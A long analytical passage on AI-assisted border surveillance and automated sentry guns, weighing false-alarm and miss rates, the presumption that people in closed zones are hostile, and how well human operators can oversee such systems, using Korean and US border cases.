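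The method also works only under narrow conditions. The drone flew about 35 m above the ground, and Venkat and Anjali note that it moved at 1 m per second and that people had to stay still and be warmer than their surroundings. The method could help rescuers search a small area after a tower has lost sight of someone, but it could not easily watch a long border around the clock.

### What carries over to a fixed tower

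A tower cannot use the Austrian drone's method because it does not move. If a bush stands between the camera and a person, it hides the person until they walk out from behind it. Looking sideways also puts more vegetation in the way than looking straight down, except where the tower stands high above open ground.

Technicians can adjust a tower to its own site, for example by telling the software to ignore a rock that triggers an alert every morning. The increase in false alarms at new locations should therefore matter most when an agency installs a tower, moves a truck-mounted one or copies settings from one site to another. A change of season may also increase false alarms. *WiSARD* (2023), which presents visual and thermal images for wilderness search, notes that the same location can look very different from one season to another.

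Towers can also use radar that detects movement. It can pick out a walker whose clothes match the ground, so the poor results for earth tones probably apply less to people on foot. They remain relevant to people who sit or lie still, because the tower then depends on its cameras. A thermal camera relies on differences in temperature rather than bright clothing. On a summer afternoon, desert ground can be about as warm as skin, and the contrast that makes people stand out at night may almost disappear.

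An opponent can also exploit false alarms. The German volunteers marked barrels and tarpaulins that nobody had placed as decoys. Someone who wanted to distract a patrol could leave a heated dummy on a hillside for very little money, and a detector that looks for a warm, upright shape might well report it. Detectors therefore need separate tests with decoys, even if they have excellent results on ordinary rocks and animals.

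### A false alarm every four and a half minutes

South Korea's front-line surveillance system combines cameras and sensors along the border fence. Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* reports a Joint Chiefs of Staff analysis covering February to June 2020, in which each company's outpost had a false alarm every 4 minutes and 30 seconds on average. A bird landing or a strong wind could set one off.

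That is 320 false alarms a day for each company. If one person a year crossed a company's sector and the system detected that person, about one alarm in 117,000 would be real. Removing 95% of the false alarms would still leave 16 a day.

The figure warrants some caution because, according to Yang, the Joint Chiefs carried out the analysis to justify buying a replacement system, so they had no incentive to make the old one look good. He also reports 2,749 malfunctions and errors between September 2015 and August 2020, or 1.5 a day. At 320 a day, one outpost would pass that total in nine days, so the count cannot include every false alarm. It is probably closer to a list of faults, and quoting it as the false-alarm record would make the system look far better than it was.

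According to Yang, the companies that supplied the system to the military failed the test evaluation, and the system passed only because the military then relaxed the performance requirements considerably. He attributes this to commanders who wanted the installation to count as an achievement.

He also complains that the "detection range" is about 50 m on the central and western front and 30 m in the east, compared with a few metres at civilian airports. This apparently refers to how precisely an alarm locates the disturbance. If so, soldiers who respond have to search a stretch of fence, and may not be able to tell whether a bird, the wind or a person set off the alarm.

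### What the AI upgrade is said to have changed

The 22nd Division, which guards the eastern end of the border and part of the coast, was the first to receive new AI cameras under an upgrade that began in 2022. A military inspection in 2021 had found frequent false alarms there, and Yang reports that the inspectors blamed ageing equipment. According to The Korea Times' *S. Korea to strengthen border surveillance with AI technology*, the procurement agency promised software that would detect humans and animals and minimise false alarms. If the software can tell a person from an animal, it should suppress alarms from birds, but it might not help when people crawl or when fog obscures the difference between a person and an animal.

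The supplier, S-1, finished installing the cameras in December 2024. On 3 January 2025 the agency said that they worked efficiently by day, at night and in poor weather, and had helped reduce weaknesses caused by false alarms. Majumdar reports this claim in *South Korea to install enhanced border surveillance systems*, written for the defence publisher Janes, and adds that the agency had earlier declined to give Janes more information about the cameras. There is no figure for the detection rate or for false alarms before or after the upgrade.

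The claim is also weak because the agency made it within about a month of completing the work. Some cameras may have been running for longer, but the complete system had not yet been through a spring, a summer monsoon or an autumn. *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) mentions a successful purchase test in 2023, so the military presumably has some results it could publish. Yang lists S-1 among the companies that failed the evaluation of the original system. That failure makes the missing figures more important, though it does not show that S-1's new cameras are poor.

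Lee, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy analysis for the AI-based Scientific Border Security System based on Radar*, write that the existing front-line system had relatively high detection and identification rates in good weather but fell somewhat short in rain and fog. They tested a radar-based AI system, already in use with one division, as a possible remedy. Radar is a sensible addition because radio waves pass through fog much better than light or heat radiation does. But it gives less detail about what is moving, so soldiers would still need a clear picture to tell a deer from a person.

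Misses are harder to document than false alarms. Yang reports that the old system did not work properly during a defection in November 2020. North Korea claimed that small drones had crossed the border from the South in September 2025 and January 2026, and a South Korean civilian said he had sent one. NK News' *Why stopping drones from entering North Korea will be easier said than done* (2026) reports that the South Korean military did not intercept the drones and that it was unclear whether the military had detected them.

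One explanation is that the system was set up mainly to detect incoming threats. Shin Seung-ki, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, said that detection and response priorities differ for objects that leave South Korean territory. The drones may also have flown where coverage was thinner or where a stronger signal was needed to trigger an alert. The case illustrates how a detector can miss something because of its settings rather than a sensor fault, though it provides little evidence of how well cameras detect people on foot.

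South Korea's military will soon have a chance to collect better evidence on detector errors. According to UA.News' *South Korea plans border guard brigades*, specialised border units will start work in the 5th and 22nd Divisions on 1 October 2027, and the army will assess their performance before creating larger ones. It plans to finish upgrading front-line surveillance by 2028. If the army recorded a year of alarms and sent soldiers to approach the fence unannounced in different weather, it could estimate false alarms and misses before removing most of the guards.

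### What American agencies have counted

The US Inspector General's 2005 figures are poor evidence of how many false alarms a modern AI tower produces, because they came from buried sensors that could not classify what they detected.

A later report from a DHS oversight office covers technology on the southwest border from 2014 to early 2020. Defense Daily's *Shifting Priorities, Outdated Systems Hamper Border Security Tech Deployments and Use* attributes the problems in that period to changing priorities and ageing equipment, among other things. These factors can explain why a tower is missing or out of order, but they do not directly affect whether its software recognises a person.

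GAO reports only that the current towers met their detection requirement, without giving the measured rate or the distance, weather or terrain of the test. The public would learn much more from a figure such as "90% of walking adults at 3 km in clear weather", and agents would know how much work to expect if they also had the matching number of false alerts per day. Publishing an average for each type of terrain would help smugglers little, especially since they can already see where many of the towers stand.

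### Errors that matter to a gun

The software in the search-and-rescue tests looked for people or for anything unusual. The tests did not require it to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the results do not measure how well an automated weapon could choose a lawful target. They are relevant to the earlier step of detection, because a weapon that cannot reliably detect people cannot reliably recognise when they surrender.

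If an automated gun mistakes a rock for a person, nobody is there to be hit, but the gun wastes ammunition and gives away its position, and near an armed neighbour the shots themselves could be dangerous. If the software correctly detects a person who is a lost hiker, the gun may kill someone who posed no threat, even though the detector made no error. Better cameras and more varied training images can reduce how often the gun fires at rocks, but they do much less to protect the hiker, whose safety depends on what the gun's owner has assumed about anyone found in that place.

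## Whether people found in a remote area can be presumed hostile

The owner of an automatic gun might reply that no hiker could get lost where it stands. That reply belongs to the main argument for automatic fire at a remote border, the argument from emptiness:

1. Nobody has an innocent reason to be in the area.
2. The machine reliably detects people there.
3. It may therefore attack anyone it detects.

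Better cameras and software support the claim that a system can detect people, but even a perfect detector can't establish why someone is there. When South Korea presented an armed guard robot, its Commerce Ministry said the machine could tell people from vehicles up to 1.2 miles away by day, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. Telling a person from a vehicle doesn't establish whether that person is a soldier, a farmer or a child.

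Velez-Green makes the fullest case that no innocent person would be in such an area. He concedes that robotic sensors cannot distinguish combatants from other people, so his argument depends entirely on the location. He writes that the Korean DMZ is so heavily fortified that it contains no civilians, and that most North Korean refugees go around it through China, Laos and Thailand. He concludes that anyone within range of the gun is "reasonably presumed" to be a combatant.

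A smuggler, an enemy soldier repairing a fence, and a raider about to kill someone all lack an innocent reason to be in a closed zone, but only the raider is an immediate threat. A fence with warning signs is good evidence that the people inside it have no permission to be there, but much weaker evidence that they are about to attack.

### 200 people in a closed strip

Suppose a state fences off a strip of land along its border and bans entry. In one year 200 people enter anyway. Four are armed infiltrators, and the others are farmers looking for lost animals, hikers, defectors, and the state's own soldiers who have strayed off their route. A gun in the strip fires at every person it detects. Even if it detects all 200 people and never mistakes an animal for a person, it fires at the wrong person 196 times.

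If killing a harmless person is 1,000 times worse than letting an infiltrator reach the next guard, as in the earlier example, this gun would be acceptable only if at most one harmless person entered every 250 years. Even if killing one is only ten times worse, the limit is one every two and a half years.

Software that recognised weapons would reduce the number of mistaken shootings. If 20 of the 196 harmless people carry a rifle or something that looks like one, a gun that fires only at people who appear armed shoots those 20 and four hostile people. The other 176 harmless people are not shot, but five out of six shootings are still mistakes.

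During an open assault, a much larger share of the people in the strip are hostile. Suppose 300 attackers cross the same strip in one hour. Harmless people normally enter about once every 45 hours. Even if the fighting drove them into the strip at 100 times the usual rate, only about two would enter during the assault. If a gun fired at everyone, about two of its 302 targets would be harmless, or less than 1%. Holding fire is also more dangerous in an assault, because the attackers may overrun a post and kill its defenders. If letting one attacker through were as bad as killing one harmless person, firing would do less harm than holding fire as long as more than half the targets were hostile.

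The gun and its software are the same in both cases, so somebody or something has to recognise that an assault has begun, and counting people is not enough to do that. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that Saudi border guards had killed at least hundreds of Ethiopian migrants and asylum seekers who tried to cross from Yemen between March 2022 and June 2023. A Saudi government source called the allegations "unfounded", according to CBS News' *They fired on us like rain*. As the Human Rights Watch report illustrates, a large group of people at a militarised border may be migrants, and a program that treated every large group as an assault would fire on them. The report is not evidence about errors of recognition, because it accuses human guards of killing migrants, not of mistaking them for soldiers.

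### Who crosses the Korean border

The presumption should be strongest in Korea, where two armies face each other across mined ground. But Velez-Green's point about refugees does not establish it. According to CBS News' *North Korean soldier crosses border in suspected defection*, 236 North Koreans reached the South in 2024, and most defectors go through China. Few defectors therefore cross the DMZ, but the owner of a gun needs to know what share of the people in the DMZ are defectors. If two or three of the 236, about 1%, had walked across, and two or three armed infiltrators had come the same year, about half of those entering would have been defectors. Civilians also live inside the DMZ, in the South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong.

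On the night of 23 June 2026 a North Korean soldier crossed near Cheorwon, on the central front. *North Korean soldier defects across Cheorwon border* (Yun, 2026) reports that he was unarmed and probably in his early twenties. South Korean soldiers tracked him with thermal devices and other equipment and guided him across safely. He was the fourth North Korean to cross since June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *1 NK soldier in custody after crossing border into S. Korea* (2026). Two civilians crossed in July 2025, one of whom had to be rescued at the Han River estuary, and a staff sergeant who wanted to defect crossed in October. A gun that treated everyone as hostile could have killed any of them who came within its range.

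Many more of those who cross are North Korean soldiers at work. The Korea Times' *N. Korean troops cross MDL more than 20 times in August* (2026) reports that troops crossed the military boundary more often that month than in all of 2025, which had 17 reported cases. A Joint Chiefs of Staff official linked the crossings to the North's work on unfinished fortifications and saw no sign of unusual activity. South Korean rules require soldiers to broadcast warnings when North Korean troops approach the line and to fire warning shots if the troops cross it. The Korea Times' *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026) describes a case in which the North Koreans went back after the shots.

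Velez-Green is right that the people here are combatants, but the South Korean military does not consider this a sufficient reason to kill them. If an automatic gun had been in range, the same crossings could have led to more than 20 shootings in a month. Detected crossings are a better guide than all crossings to whom the gun would shoot, because it cannot fire at people its sensors miss. However, the count may understate the share of all crossings that are hostile, because it leaves out infiltrators nobody noticed.

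A defector also prompted the order for the 22nd Division's AI cameras. According to NK News' *South Korea to install AI system at border after security breach embarrassment*, the defence ministry announced the system after troops had been slow to catch him, and the division's commander lost his job over the crossing. Finding such a man sooner is useful whether he is a spy or needs help, so the cameras can be used without presuming that he is hostile.

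Land south of the DMZ is empty only to the extent that the government keeps people out. Residents and farmers need military permission to live or work in a buffer zone there. Sinico (2026), in *South Korea to shrink security buffer zone to North Korea*, reports that from 2027 the zone will shrink from 10 km to an average of 6 km, easing restrictions on about 270 square kilometres. Residents hope this will bring more farming and tourism. A ministry can therefore change who is likely to be in an area, while a gun programmed under the old rules would still treat the area as closed. This particular change does not put farmers or hikers directly in front of a gun that faces north from the edge of the DMZ.

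### Migrants and a goatherd

Even Velez-Green would not use automatic guns on the US border with Mexico. Enforcement there has pushed migrants into the desert, so a person's presence in a remote area may be evidence against hostility. In The Intercept's *When Soldiers Patrol the Border, Civilians Get Killed* (2018), the sociologist Timothy Dunn said that searchers had recovered almost 8,000 sets of human remains in 20 years. Someone who avoids roads and hides from cameras may only be afraid of deportation.

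The death of Esequiel Hernández shows how presuming hostility can mislead human guards too. He was 18 and lived in Redford, Texas, a village of about 100 people. On 20 May 1997, after school, he took his family's goats to the Rio Grande, past the ruins of a mission and through an abandoned army post (The Tyee, 2006). He carried a 70-year-old .22 rifle because wild dogs had been bothering the goats.

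Four US Marines were hiding nearby in camouflage suits that made them look like shrubs. They were helping the Border Patrol follow up a tip about a smuggler. According to The Intercept, they said Hernández fired two shots in their direction. They stayed hidden and followed him, which investigators later said broke their rules. The Marines said he raised the rifle towards them again when he was nearly home. Corporal Clemente Banuelos then killed him with one shot.

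There is good reason to doubt that Hernández was aiming at them. He was right-handed and the bullet entered his right side, which suggests he was facing another way. An FBI supervisor who worked on the case said Hernández never knew anyone was there.

The Marines had correctly identified a person and a rifle, so software that detects armed people would have reported the same thing. But the Marines lacked local knowledge. A report by the Texas congressman Lamar Smith, summarised in Paulsen's *Right This Wrong*, found that nobody had told them that innocent people in the area often carried weapons, that family homes stood near their observation post, or that Hernández regularly brought his goats there. Dunn adds that the Border Patrol had told the military that about 80% of the community was involved in drug trafficking, a claim he calls "absolutely false".

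The Border Patrol's parent agency at the time denied direct responsibility. The Department of Justice (1998) said that two Texas grand juries had not indicted anyone and that its own investigation had found too little evidence for a federal prosecution. The government paid the family $1 million to settle a civil claim.

This case weakens any objection to automatic guns that assumes a human guard would have known better. But it doesn't support using them, because a gun programmed with the Marines' briefing would apply the same false assumption to everyone who came within range. The Marines could at least have called out to Hernández or asked the sheriff which residents kept goats by the river. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* reports that active-duty troops are now in the area for the first time in 30 years, so their briefings about its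 residents matter again.

### A soldier who surrenders or cannot move

Even an enemy soldier who entered the strip to attack may stop being a lawful target. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on soldiers who clearly surrender or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, argues that a machine can recognise surrender without inferring what a soldier is thinking. Soldiers who want to surrender have to make it clear, for example by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, showing a white flag or saying so. Machines can learn to recognise such signs, and some existing systems already do. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of the South Korean sentry robot being tested with a surrendering soldier, but the photograph does not show how often the robot was right. Surrender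 is harder to recognise at a distance. In the earlier example of a thermal camera at 2 km, an adult was six pixels tall, and raised arms would add only one or two.

The article also argues that machines can already recognise enemy uniforms. That is plausible in daylight at close range, but a thermal camera does not show the colour of cloth. A defecting soldier may also wear the same uniform as a raiding one.

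*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that when wounded people are attacked, the law judges the attackers by the information reasonably available to them. Infantry clearing a trench can see that an enemy is helpless, but a pilot flying past often cannot, so the pilot is not held to the same standard. This is a fair defence of the pilot, but it applies poorly to a sentry gun, because the gun stays in one place and an operator can keep its camera on a person for several minutes.

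The gun's first burst may also leave a person lying wounded, unable to raise a hand. Software that fires at anything it labels a person would fire again. A rule that the gun must stop firing when its target stops moving would protect many wounded people. It might also spare an attacker who pretends to be dead, but an operator could keep watching him.

### Warnings, fences and time limits

Operators of automatic guns can put up a fence, broadcast a warning and fire only at people who keep coming, so defenders of these guns do not have to claim that everyone in the strip is hostile from the moment they enter. The South Korean robot could also sound an alarm or fire rubber bullets.

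In the example of the closed strip, suppose warnings turn back 90% of harmless people and no infiltrators. About 20 harmless people and four infiltrators remain, so a gun that fires at all of them is wrong five times out of six. If the gun also spares unarmed people, and harmless people with rifles heed warnings as often as other harmless people, about two harmless people and four infiltrators remain. Together, the two limits reduce wrongful shootings from 196 a year to about two, but a third of the people shot are still harmless.

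Some harmless people can obey a warning more easily than others, so those who ignore it are not a random sample. Soldiers building a fence can go home, and a farmer can walk away, but someone who is deaf, does not know the language or has collapsed cannot respond. A defector may be in more danger if he goes back, so an order to turn around leaves defectors among those at greatest risk. An order to stop and wait would be safer because a defector could obey it, but somebody would then have to fetch him.

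Limits on time and area are a stronger reply. A state could test whether an area meets Velez-Green's condition that civilians stay out of it by running the sensors for a year with the gun unloaded and sending a patrol to identify each person detected. If the patrols found no harmless people, the true average could still be as high as three a year, at 95% confidence. If four infiltrators also entered each year, up to three in seven shootings could be mistakes. Ten years without a harmless entrant would lower that maximum to about 7% of shootings.

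Loading the gun only during an attack reduces the danger much faster, because very few harmless people are likely to enter in any one hour.

### Firing only at drones or vehicles

Another response is to prevent the gun from firing at people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that when the target is equipment, a weapon can often distinguish lawful targets from others by recognising objects. A tank is almost always military, whatever its crew intend, but a person's shape doesn't show which side he is on. Better object recognition therefore helps a weapon aimed at tanks much more than one aimed at people.

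An uncrewed drone is the easiest case, because nobody is on board. If the software makes a mistake, the owner usually loses only a machine, so firing at a drone requires much less certainty than firing at a person. But according to Sinico, South Korea is making it easier to get approval for farm drones near the border, so a drone there may belong to a farmer. Bullets that miss the drone may also hit someone in a nearby field.

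Vehicles are a harder case because they carry people. A truck near a border may hold soldiers, migrants or a family carrying vegetables. The article accepts that an anti-tank weapon might attack civilian construction vehicles, but argues that this makes particular uses of the weapon unlawful, not the weapon itself, and that commanders have to consider who is likely to be in the area. That is sensible, but it leaves open the question of who might be there.

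The campaign group Article 36 wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its briefing paper *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that such a ban would not deal with every concern about these weapons. The distinction between weapons that target people and those that do not is useful at a border, but it leaves a large gap, because a gun that does not target people cannot stop infiltrators on foot, who are one of the main reasons for installing it.

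### Is a gun better than a landmine?

An ordinary antipersonnel mine explodes under any soldier, child or animal that steps on it. It gives no warning, cannot recognise surrender, and may still be dangerous decades after a war. An automated gun can ignore animals, warn people and hold its fire, and it stops working when its power runs out. Anyone who accepts mines at a border therefore seems to have little reason to reject a gun that discriminates better.

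But a mine threatens only the people who step on it. The June defector may have found a section of the border where the North had not finished its barriers, or a gap in surveillance, according to Yun. An SGR-A1 with a range of 800 metres could cover about one square kilometre of open ground. Suppose each person who enters the closed strip has a 10% chance of setting off a mine. The mines would hit about 20 of the 196 harmless people and probably stop none of the four infiltrators, while the gun that fires at everyone would hit all 196 and stop all four. The gun is safer for harmless people only if it has limits like those above, which reduced its mistakes to two a year.

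The comparison with mines has become more practical in Europe. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have recently withdrawn from the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel mines. If one of them would otherwise lay a minefield, installing a gun with strict limits instead could save lives. This reason does not apply to a state that has ruled out mines. It also does not apply to a state that adds guns to a minefield, because people who enter then face both.

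### The version that survives

Once these cases are taken into account, a much narrower argument is still defensible:

1. An armed attack is under way in a closed area, and a person who knows the situation has confirmed it.
2. Records of who enters the area show that harmless people are very rarely there.
3. The gun reliably detects people, spares those who surrender or stop moving, and has an operator who can switch it off.
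4. It may therefore fire at people who keep advancing, until the attack ends.

A similar argument for firing on uncrewed drones needs less evidence, because a mistake is less likely to kill anyone. Neither argument justifies firing automatically at people on a policed frontier. Even if everyone who crossed it did so illegally, that would not be a reason to shoot them.

Defenders can object that a surprise attack may be over before anyone has confirmed it, so the gun has to be ready to fire beforehand. This objection is serious when a sniper is already in range, but weaker when attackers have to approach on foot, because the sensors can raise the alarm while the gun is still locked. If a gun were left ready to fire every night, most of the people who entered its range would be like those in the closed strip, very few of whom came to attack.

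## What a human supervisor can catch

The limited argument for an automatic gun depends on a person confirming that an attack has begun and switching the gun off if it aims at the wrong target. Unarmed towers also need an operator to read alerts and send patrols. To correct a machine's mistake, the operator needs enough time, information the software has not already used, the skill to interpret it, the authority to refuse, and a workload that leaves room to think. Liu and Xu describe similar conditions for human control and add that a refusal has to take effect. An operator has very little control if the software can overrule that refusal.

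### Approval before firing and a veto during firing

A gun that waits for approval and a gun that fires unless someone stops it require the same judgement from the operator, but only the second fires when the operator is distracted. Suppose that over several years the software aims at 100 harmless people and 100 attackers. The operator is busy or not paying attention in 30% of cases and judges correctly in nine out of ten of the rest.

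| | Gun waits for approval | Gun fires unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people it fires at, out of 100 | 7 | 37 |
| Attackers it fires at, out of 100 | 63 | 93 |

The operator performs equally well in both columns. Waiting for approval spares 30 harmless people and 30 attackers, so whether to require it depends on who is likely to be there. In the closed strip described earlier, with 196 harmless people and four infiltrators a year, firing without approval would stop about one more infiltrator a year but target about 59 more harmless people.

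The table overstates how much a veto can catch because it assumes the operator has time to use it. A heavy machine gun fires roughly eight to ten rounds a second, so the Super aEgis II's first burst of four or five rounds lasts about half a second, which is too short for anyone to recognise a mistake and press a button. At best, a veto during firing prevents the second burst. The gun could announce its target and count down for 30 seconds before firing, but it would then lose some of the speed gained by not waiting for approval.

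Under either arrangement, the operator usually relies on the same images as the software, so both may misidentify a blurred shape. But the operator can also know things the cameras don't show, such as that a patrol is late or a farmer has lost a cow. The operator may have time to phone someone and ask before approving a shot, but not once the gun is firing.

An operator's authority to refuse is harder to judge from the system's design. An operator who wrongly refuses may let an attacker kill a colleague, and everyone will know who refused. If an operator wrongly approves, the mistake may never be discovered unless someone identifies the person shot. An operator who is formally free to refuse may therefore still feel pressure to approve.

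### 290 alerts in a shift

The hypothetical tower raises about 22 alerts a day. An operator who covers 40 such towers for eight hours gets about 290 alerts, or one every 100 seconds. About 25 of these are real and 265 are false.

If each alert takes a minute to check, the operator is busy about 60% of the time, and an alert waits about 45 seconds on average. If each check takes 90 seconds, the average wait rises to nearly eight minutes, because the operator has so little spare time to clear a backlog. A person walking at 5 km/h covers more than 600 metres in that time. On a windy night with twice as many alerts, even one-minute checks would add up to almost ten hours of work in an eight-hour shift.

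Because 91% of alerts are false, an operator soon learns to expect a false alarm. The chance that the next ten alerts are all false is about 40%. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. If the operator came to dismiss half of all alerts at a glance, the tower and operator together would find about 48% of intruders instead of 95%, even with the same software.

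Removing the software would not solve the problem. People watching for rare signals in laboratory tasks usually miss more of them over time, often within the first half hour. An operator watching raw video is prone to the same decline and also has more screens than anyone can follow. Alerts help by directing the operator's attention to one screen, if there are few enough of them.

In *Northern Border Security*, GAO's testimony to Congress, MacLeod (2026) notes that autonomous towers do not need continuous monitoring because they alert agents. This saves labour, but an operator who looks only at alerts cannot catch the 5% of intruders that the invented tower misses.

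### The swimmer at Goseong

On 16 February 2021, cameras in the area of South Korea's 22nd Division recorded a man for three hours before any soldier noticed him. Han and Lee (2021) report in *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer* that he entered the sea in North Korea at about 7 p.m. on 15 February, wearing a diving suit and fins. He came ashore near Goseong at 1:05 a.m. By 1:38, coastal cameras had recorded him five times and the system had sounded two alarms, but soldiers busy with other tasks missed both.

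The man, who later said he wanted to defect, got past the coastal fence through a drainage pipe. Yang reports in *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times* that the pipe was 90 cm wide and 26 m long, and that the unit responsible for the area did not know it existed. Between 4:12 and 4:14, cameras along another fence recorded him three times, but no alarm sounded. Soldiers noticed him only when cameras at a checkpoint recorded him twice more, between 4:16 and 4:18. They took until 4:47 to send an alert through the military's rapid reporting system, and caught him at 7:27.

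An early report in The Korea Times (2021) mentioned at least four sightings of the North Korean man before he reached the pipe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later counted ten: five on the coast, three at the fence and two at the checkpoint. They said that soldiers had missed the first eight. The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021) gives the same figures. The newspapers were all reporting the Joint Chiefs' findings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Ditzler and Chang (2021), in *South Korean military report faults border guards for overlooking North Korean defector*, write that a spokesman declined to give them a transcript of the briefing.

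The ten sightings count appearances on camera, whether or not an alarm sounded. Soldiers missed eight of them, and only two alarms sounded during those eight, so at least six probably raised no alarm. The system was supposed to sound an alarm whenever a camera recorded a moving object, so the equipment failed as well as the guards. For most of the missed appearances, a soldier would have had to be looking at the right screen to notice anything.

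The Joint Chiefs blamed soldiers for not following procedures. Alarm fatigue could also explain the two missed alarms, since front-line outposts had been getting a false alarm every four and a half minutes the year before. But the published findings do not include the number of other alarms that night, so this is a guess. The division also had an unusually large area to watch. Han and Lee report that it guarded 30 km of land border and 70 km of coast, while other front-line units guarded 25 to 40 km of land border. Yang reports in *Three Reasons Why the Eastern Front Could Be Breached Again* that people in the military blame the division's repeated failures on the size of the area each soldier has to watch.

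Nobody answered the alarms, so if they had controlled a gun that needed human approval to fire, it would not have fired. A gun that fired unless someone stopped it could have killed a man who wanted to defect before any soldier knew he was there.

Guards missed other crossings for different reasons. In July 2020 a man crossed to North Korea from Ganghwa Island. Surveillance equipment recorded him seven times, but Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea* reports that sentries mistook him for floating debris. That November a North Korean climbed a border fence in Goseong, and the fence's sensors did not go off. The Korea Times' *Military inspects security posture following North Korean's border crossing* (2020) reports that soldiers caught him 14 hours later. A clearer image might have helped the sentries at Ganghwa, but the guards at Goseong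 received no alarm from the fence.

### The fence crossing of January 2022

On 1 January 2022, a man crossed the fence into the DMZ and returned to North Korea. The military believed he was the person who had climbed the fence in November 2020. According to *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*, a surveillance camera first picked him up near the Civilian Control Line at 12:51 p.m. The military sent a warning message but took no further action. An alarm sounded when he crossed the fence at 6:36 p.m. Three cameras had recorded him five times, but the soldiers who went to check found no sign of a crossing.

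Reports differ on some details. That article says six "units" went to the fence, but Associated Press (2022) describes a team of six soldiers, which is more plausible. Asia Economy's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea* also gives six people, but puts the fence crossing at 12:51 p.m. That is probably the time of the first sighting, almost six hours before the crossing.

The Joint Chiefs sent 17 people to investigate. They explained that the figure on the screen was very blurry and that the cameras had blind spots, Asia Economy reports. According to Associated Press, officials who checked the recordings could not find him immediately because of a problem with the time. The soldiers had answered the alarm, so alarm fatigue does not explain this failure. They lacked a clear picture, and their visit to the fence may have given them a reason to treat a true alarm as false.

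According to Aju Daily, a soldier wrote on Facebook that the alarm had sounded for 40 seconds and that a fellow soldier had reported a probable human, but that a superior had covered it up as a malfunction. This is one soldier's account, not an official finding. If it is true, someone had recognised that the machine's alarm was correct but lacked the authority to act on it.

After the 2021 crossing, the Joint Chiefs promised tighter discipline, and Yang reports that the defence ministry planned better equipment, a different unit structure and more troops. The failure less than a year later suggests that tighter discipline alone is a weak remedy. It provides little evidence about the AI cameras, which the division did not finish installing until 2024.

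### The same 88 people and 1,450 more sensors

On the US border with Canada, the number of sensors has grown faster than the number of staff who monitor them. GAO found a shortage of monitoring specialists, and it was worst in Swanton, the busiest sector, which covers part of the border with Quebec. Swanton accounted for 79% of northern apprehensions in fiscal year 2024 but had filled only 57% of its specialist posts. Its ground sensors had increased from 804 to 1,393 in five years.

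The Border Patrol added 1,450 ground sensors across the eight northern sectors over those five years, for a total of 4,992. The number of people in the monitoring posts was 88, the same as at the end of fiscal year 2018. If each works 40 hours a week, about 21 are on duty at any moment, or fewer than three per sector. That figure includes supervisors and doesn't account for holidays or illness.

The official in charge of workforce planning told GAO that the Border Patrol had no plans to improve recruitment or retention for these posts and expected the specialists to leave for better careers. GAO recommended that CBP make a plan. According to MacLeod, the recommendation was still open in June 2026, and DHS expected to finish the work by January 2027.

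These figures mostly concern older equipment, since the northern sectors had only three autonomous towers in September 2024. GAO also did not measure how many alerts went unanswered.

### Automation bias and false face matches

Even operators with enough time may accept the software's output too readily. Automation bias can lead them to overlook a person the software did not flag, or to accept its label when the picture shows something else. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts make both kinds of error and that training and instructions had not prevented them.

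To measure this bias, researchers have to show some people the machine's answers and give others the same cases without them. If the first group makes more errors on cases the machine got wrong, the machine's answers have misled them. A test without the machine's answers measures only how well people judge the cases on their own.

In the DHS-funded study *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check face matches. They recruited 801 people without training in face comparison and showed each 12 pairs of clear, passport-style photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial face recognition program had wrongly matched, and three showed the same person twice. The reviewers had no time limit and did not see the program's decisions. They rated their certainty on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted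 "not sure" as a judgement that the people were different.

The reviewers accepted 8.5% of false matches from the program's least strict setting and 21% from its strictest. They also rejected about a third of the true matches. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are harder for people to spot. By the paper's figures, the reviewers' detection rate fell from about 92% to 79% at the strictest setting, and the share of false matches they missed more than doubled. The paper mistakenly says that the detection rate itself fell by more than half.

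Comparing two clear portraits differs from deciding whether a few warm pixels are a person. A border operator also normally sees the software's label. Edakoth and colleagues note that seeing the program's answer could make reviewers less likely to catch its errors, so their results may understate the problem in practice, but they expect trained examiners to do better.

The finding about strict settings may still apply to towers. A high threshold stops the software from flagging most bushes, but the few it still flags are probably the ones that look most like people. An operator with the reviewers' error rates at the strictest setting would pass 67% of true alerts and 21% of false ones. The invented tower's precision would then rise to only 23%, instead of the 46% it reached with the second check in the earlier example, and the operator would dismiss a third of the intruders the tower had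 found.

### When the automated checker fails

Reliable software can also leave operators less able to work without it. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. On a border, the error could be an intruder whom nobody has reported, and the checker could be the tower's detection software. The model measures how well the whole arrangement separates errors from normal cases with a quantity called d′ (d-prime):

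d′² = untrained ability + skill from practice and training + the checker's contribution

Practice and training cost money, and skill fades without them. The organisation provides the amount that minimises the sum of this spending and the expected harm from missed errors. When the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. The table compares a weaker and a stronger checker, with false alarms fixed at 5% of normal cases.

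| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | After ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Stronger | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the stronger checker, untrained ability contributes 0.25 to d′², skill 0.48 and the checker 16, for a total of 16.73. When the checker fails, only 0.73 remains. Detection recovers over the next ten periods because the organisation starts training people again.

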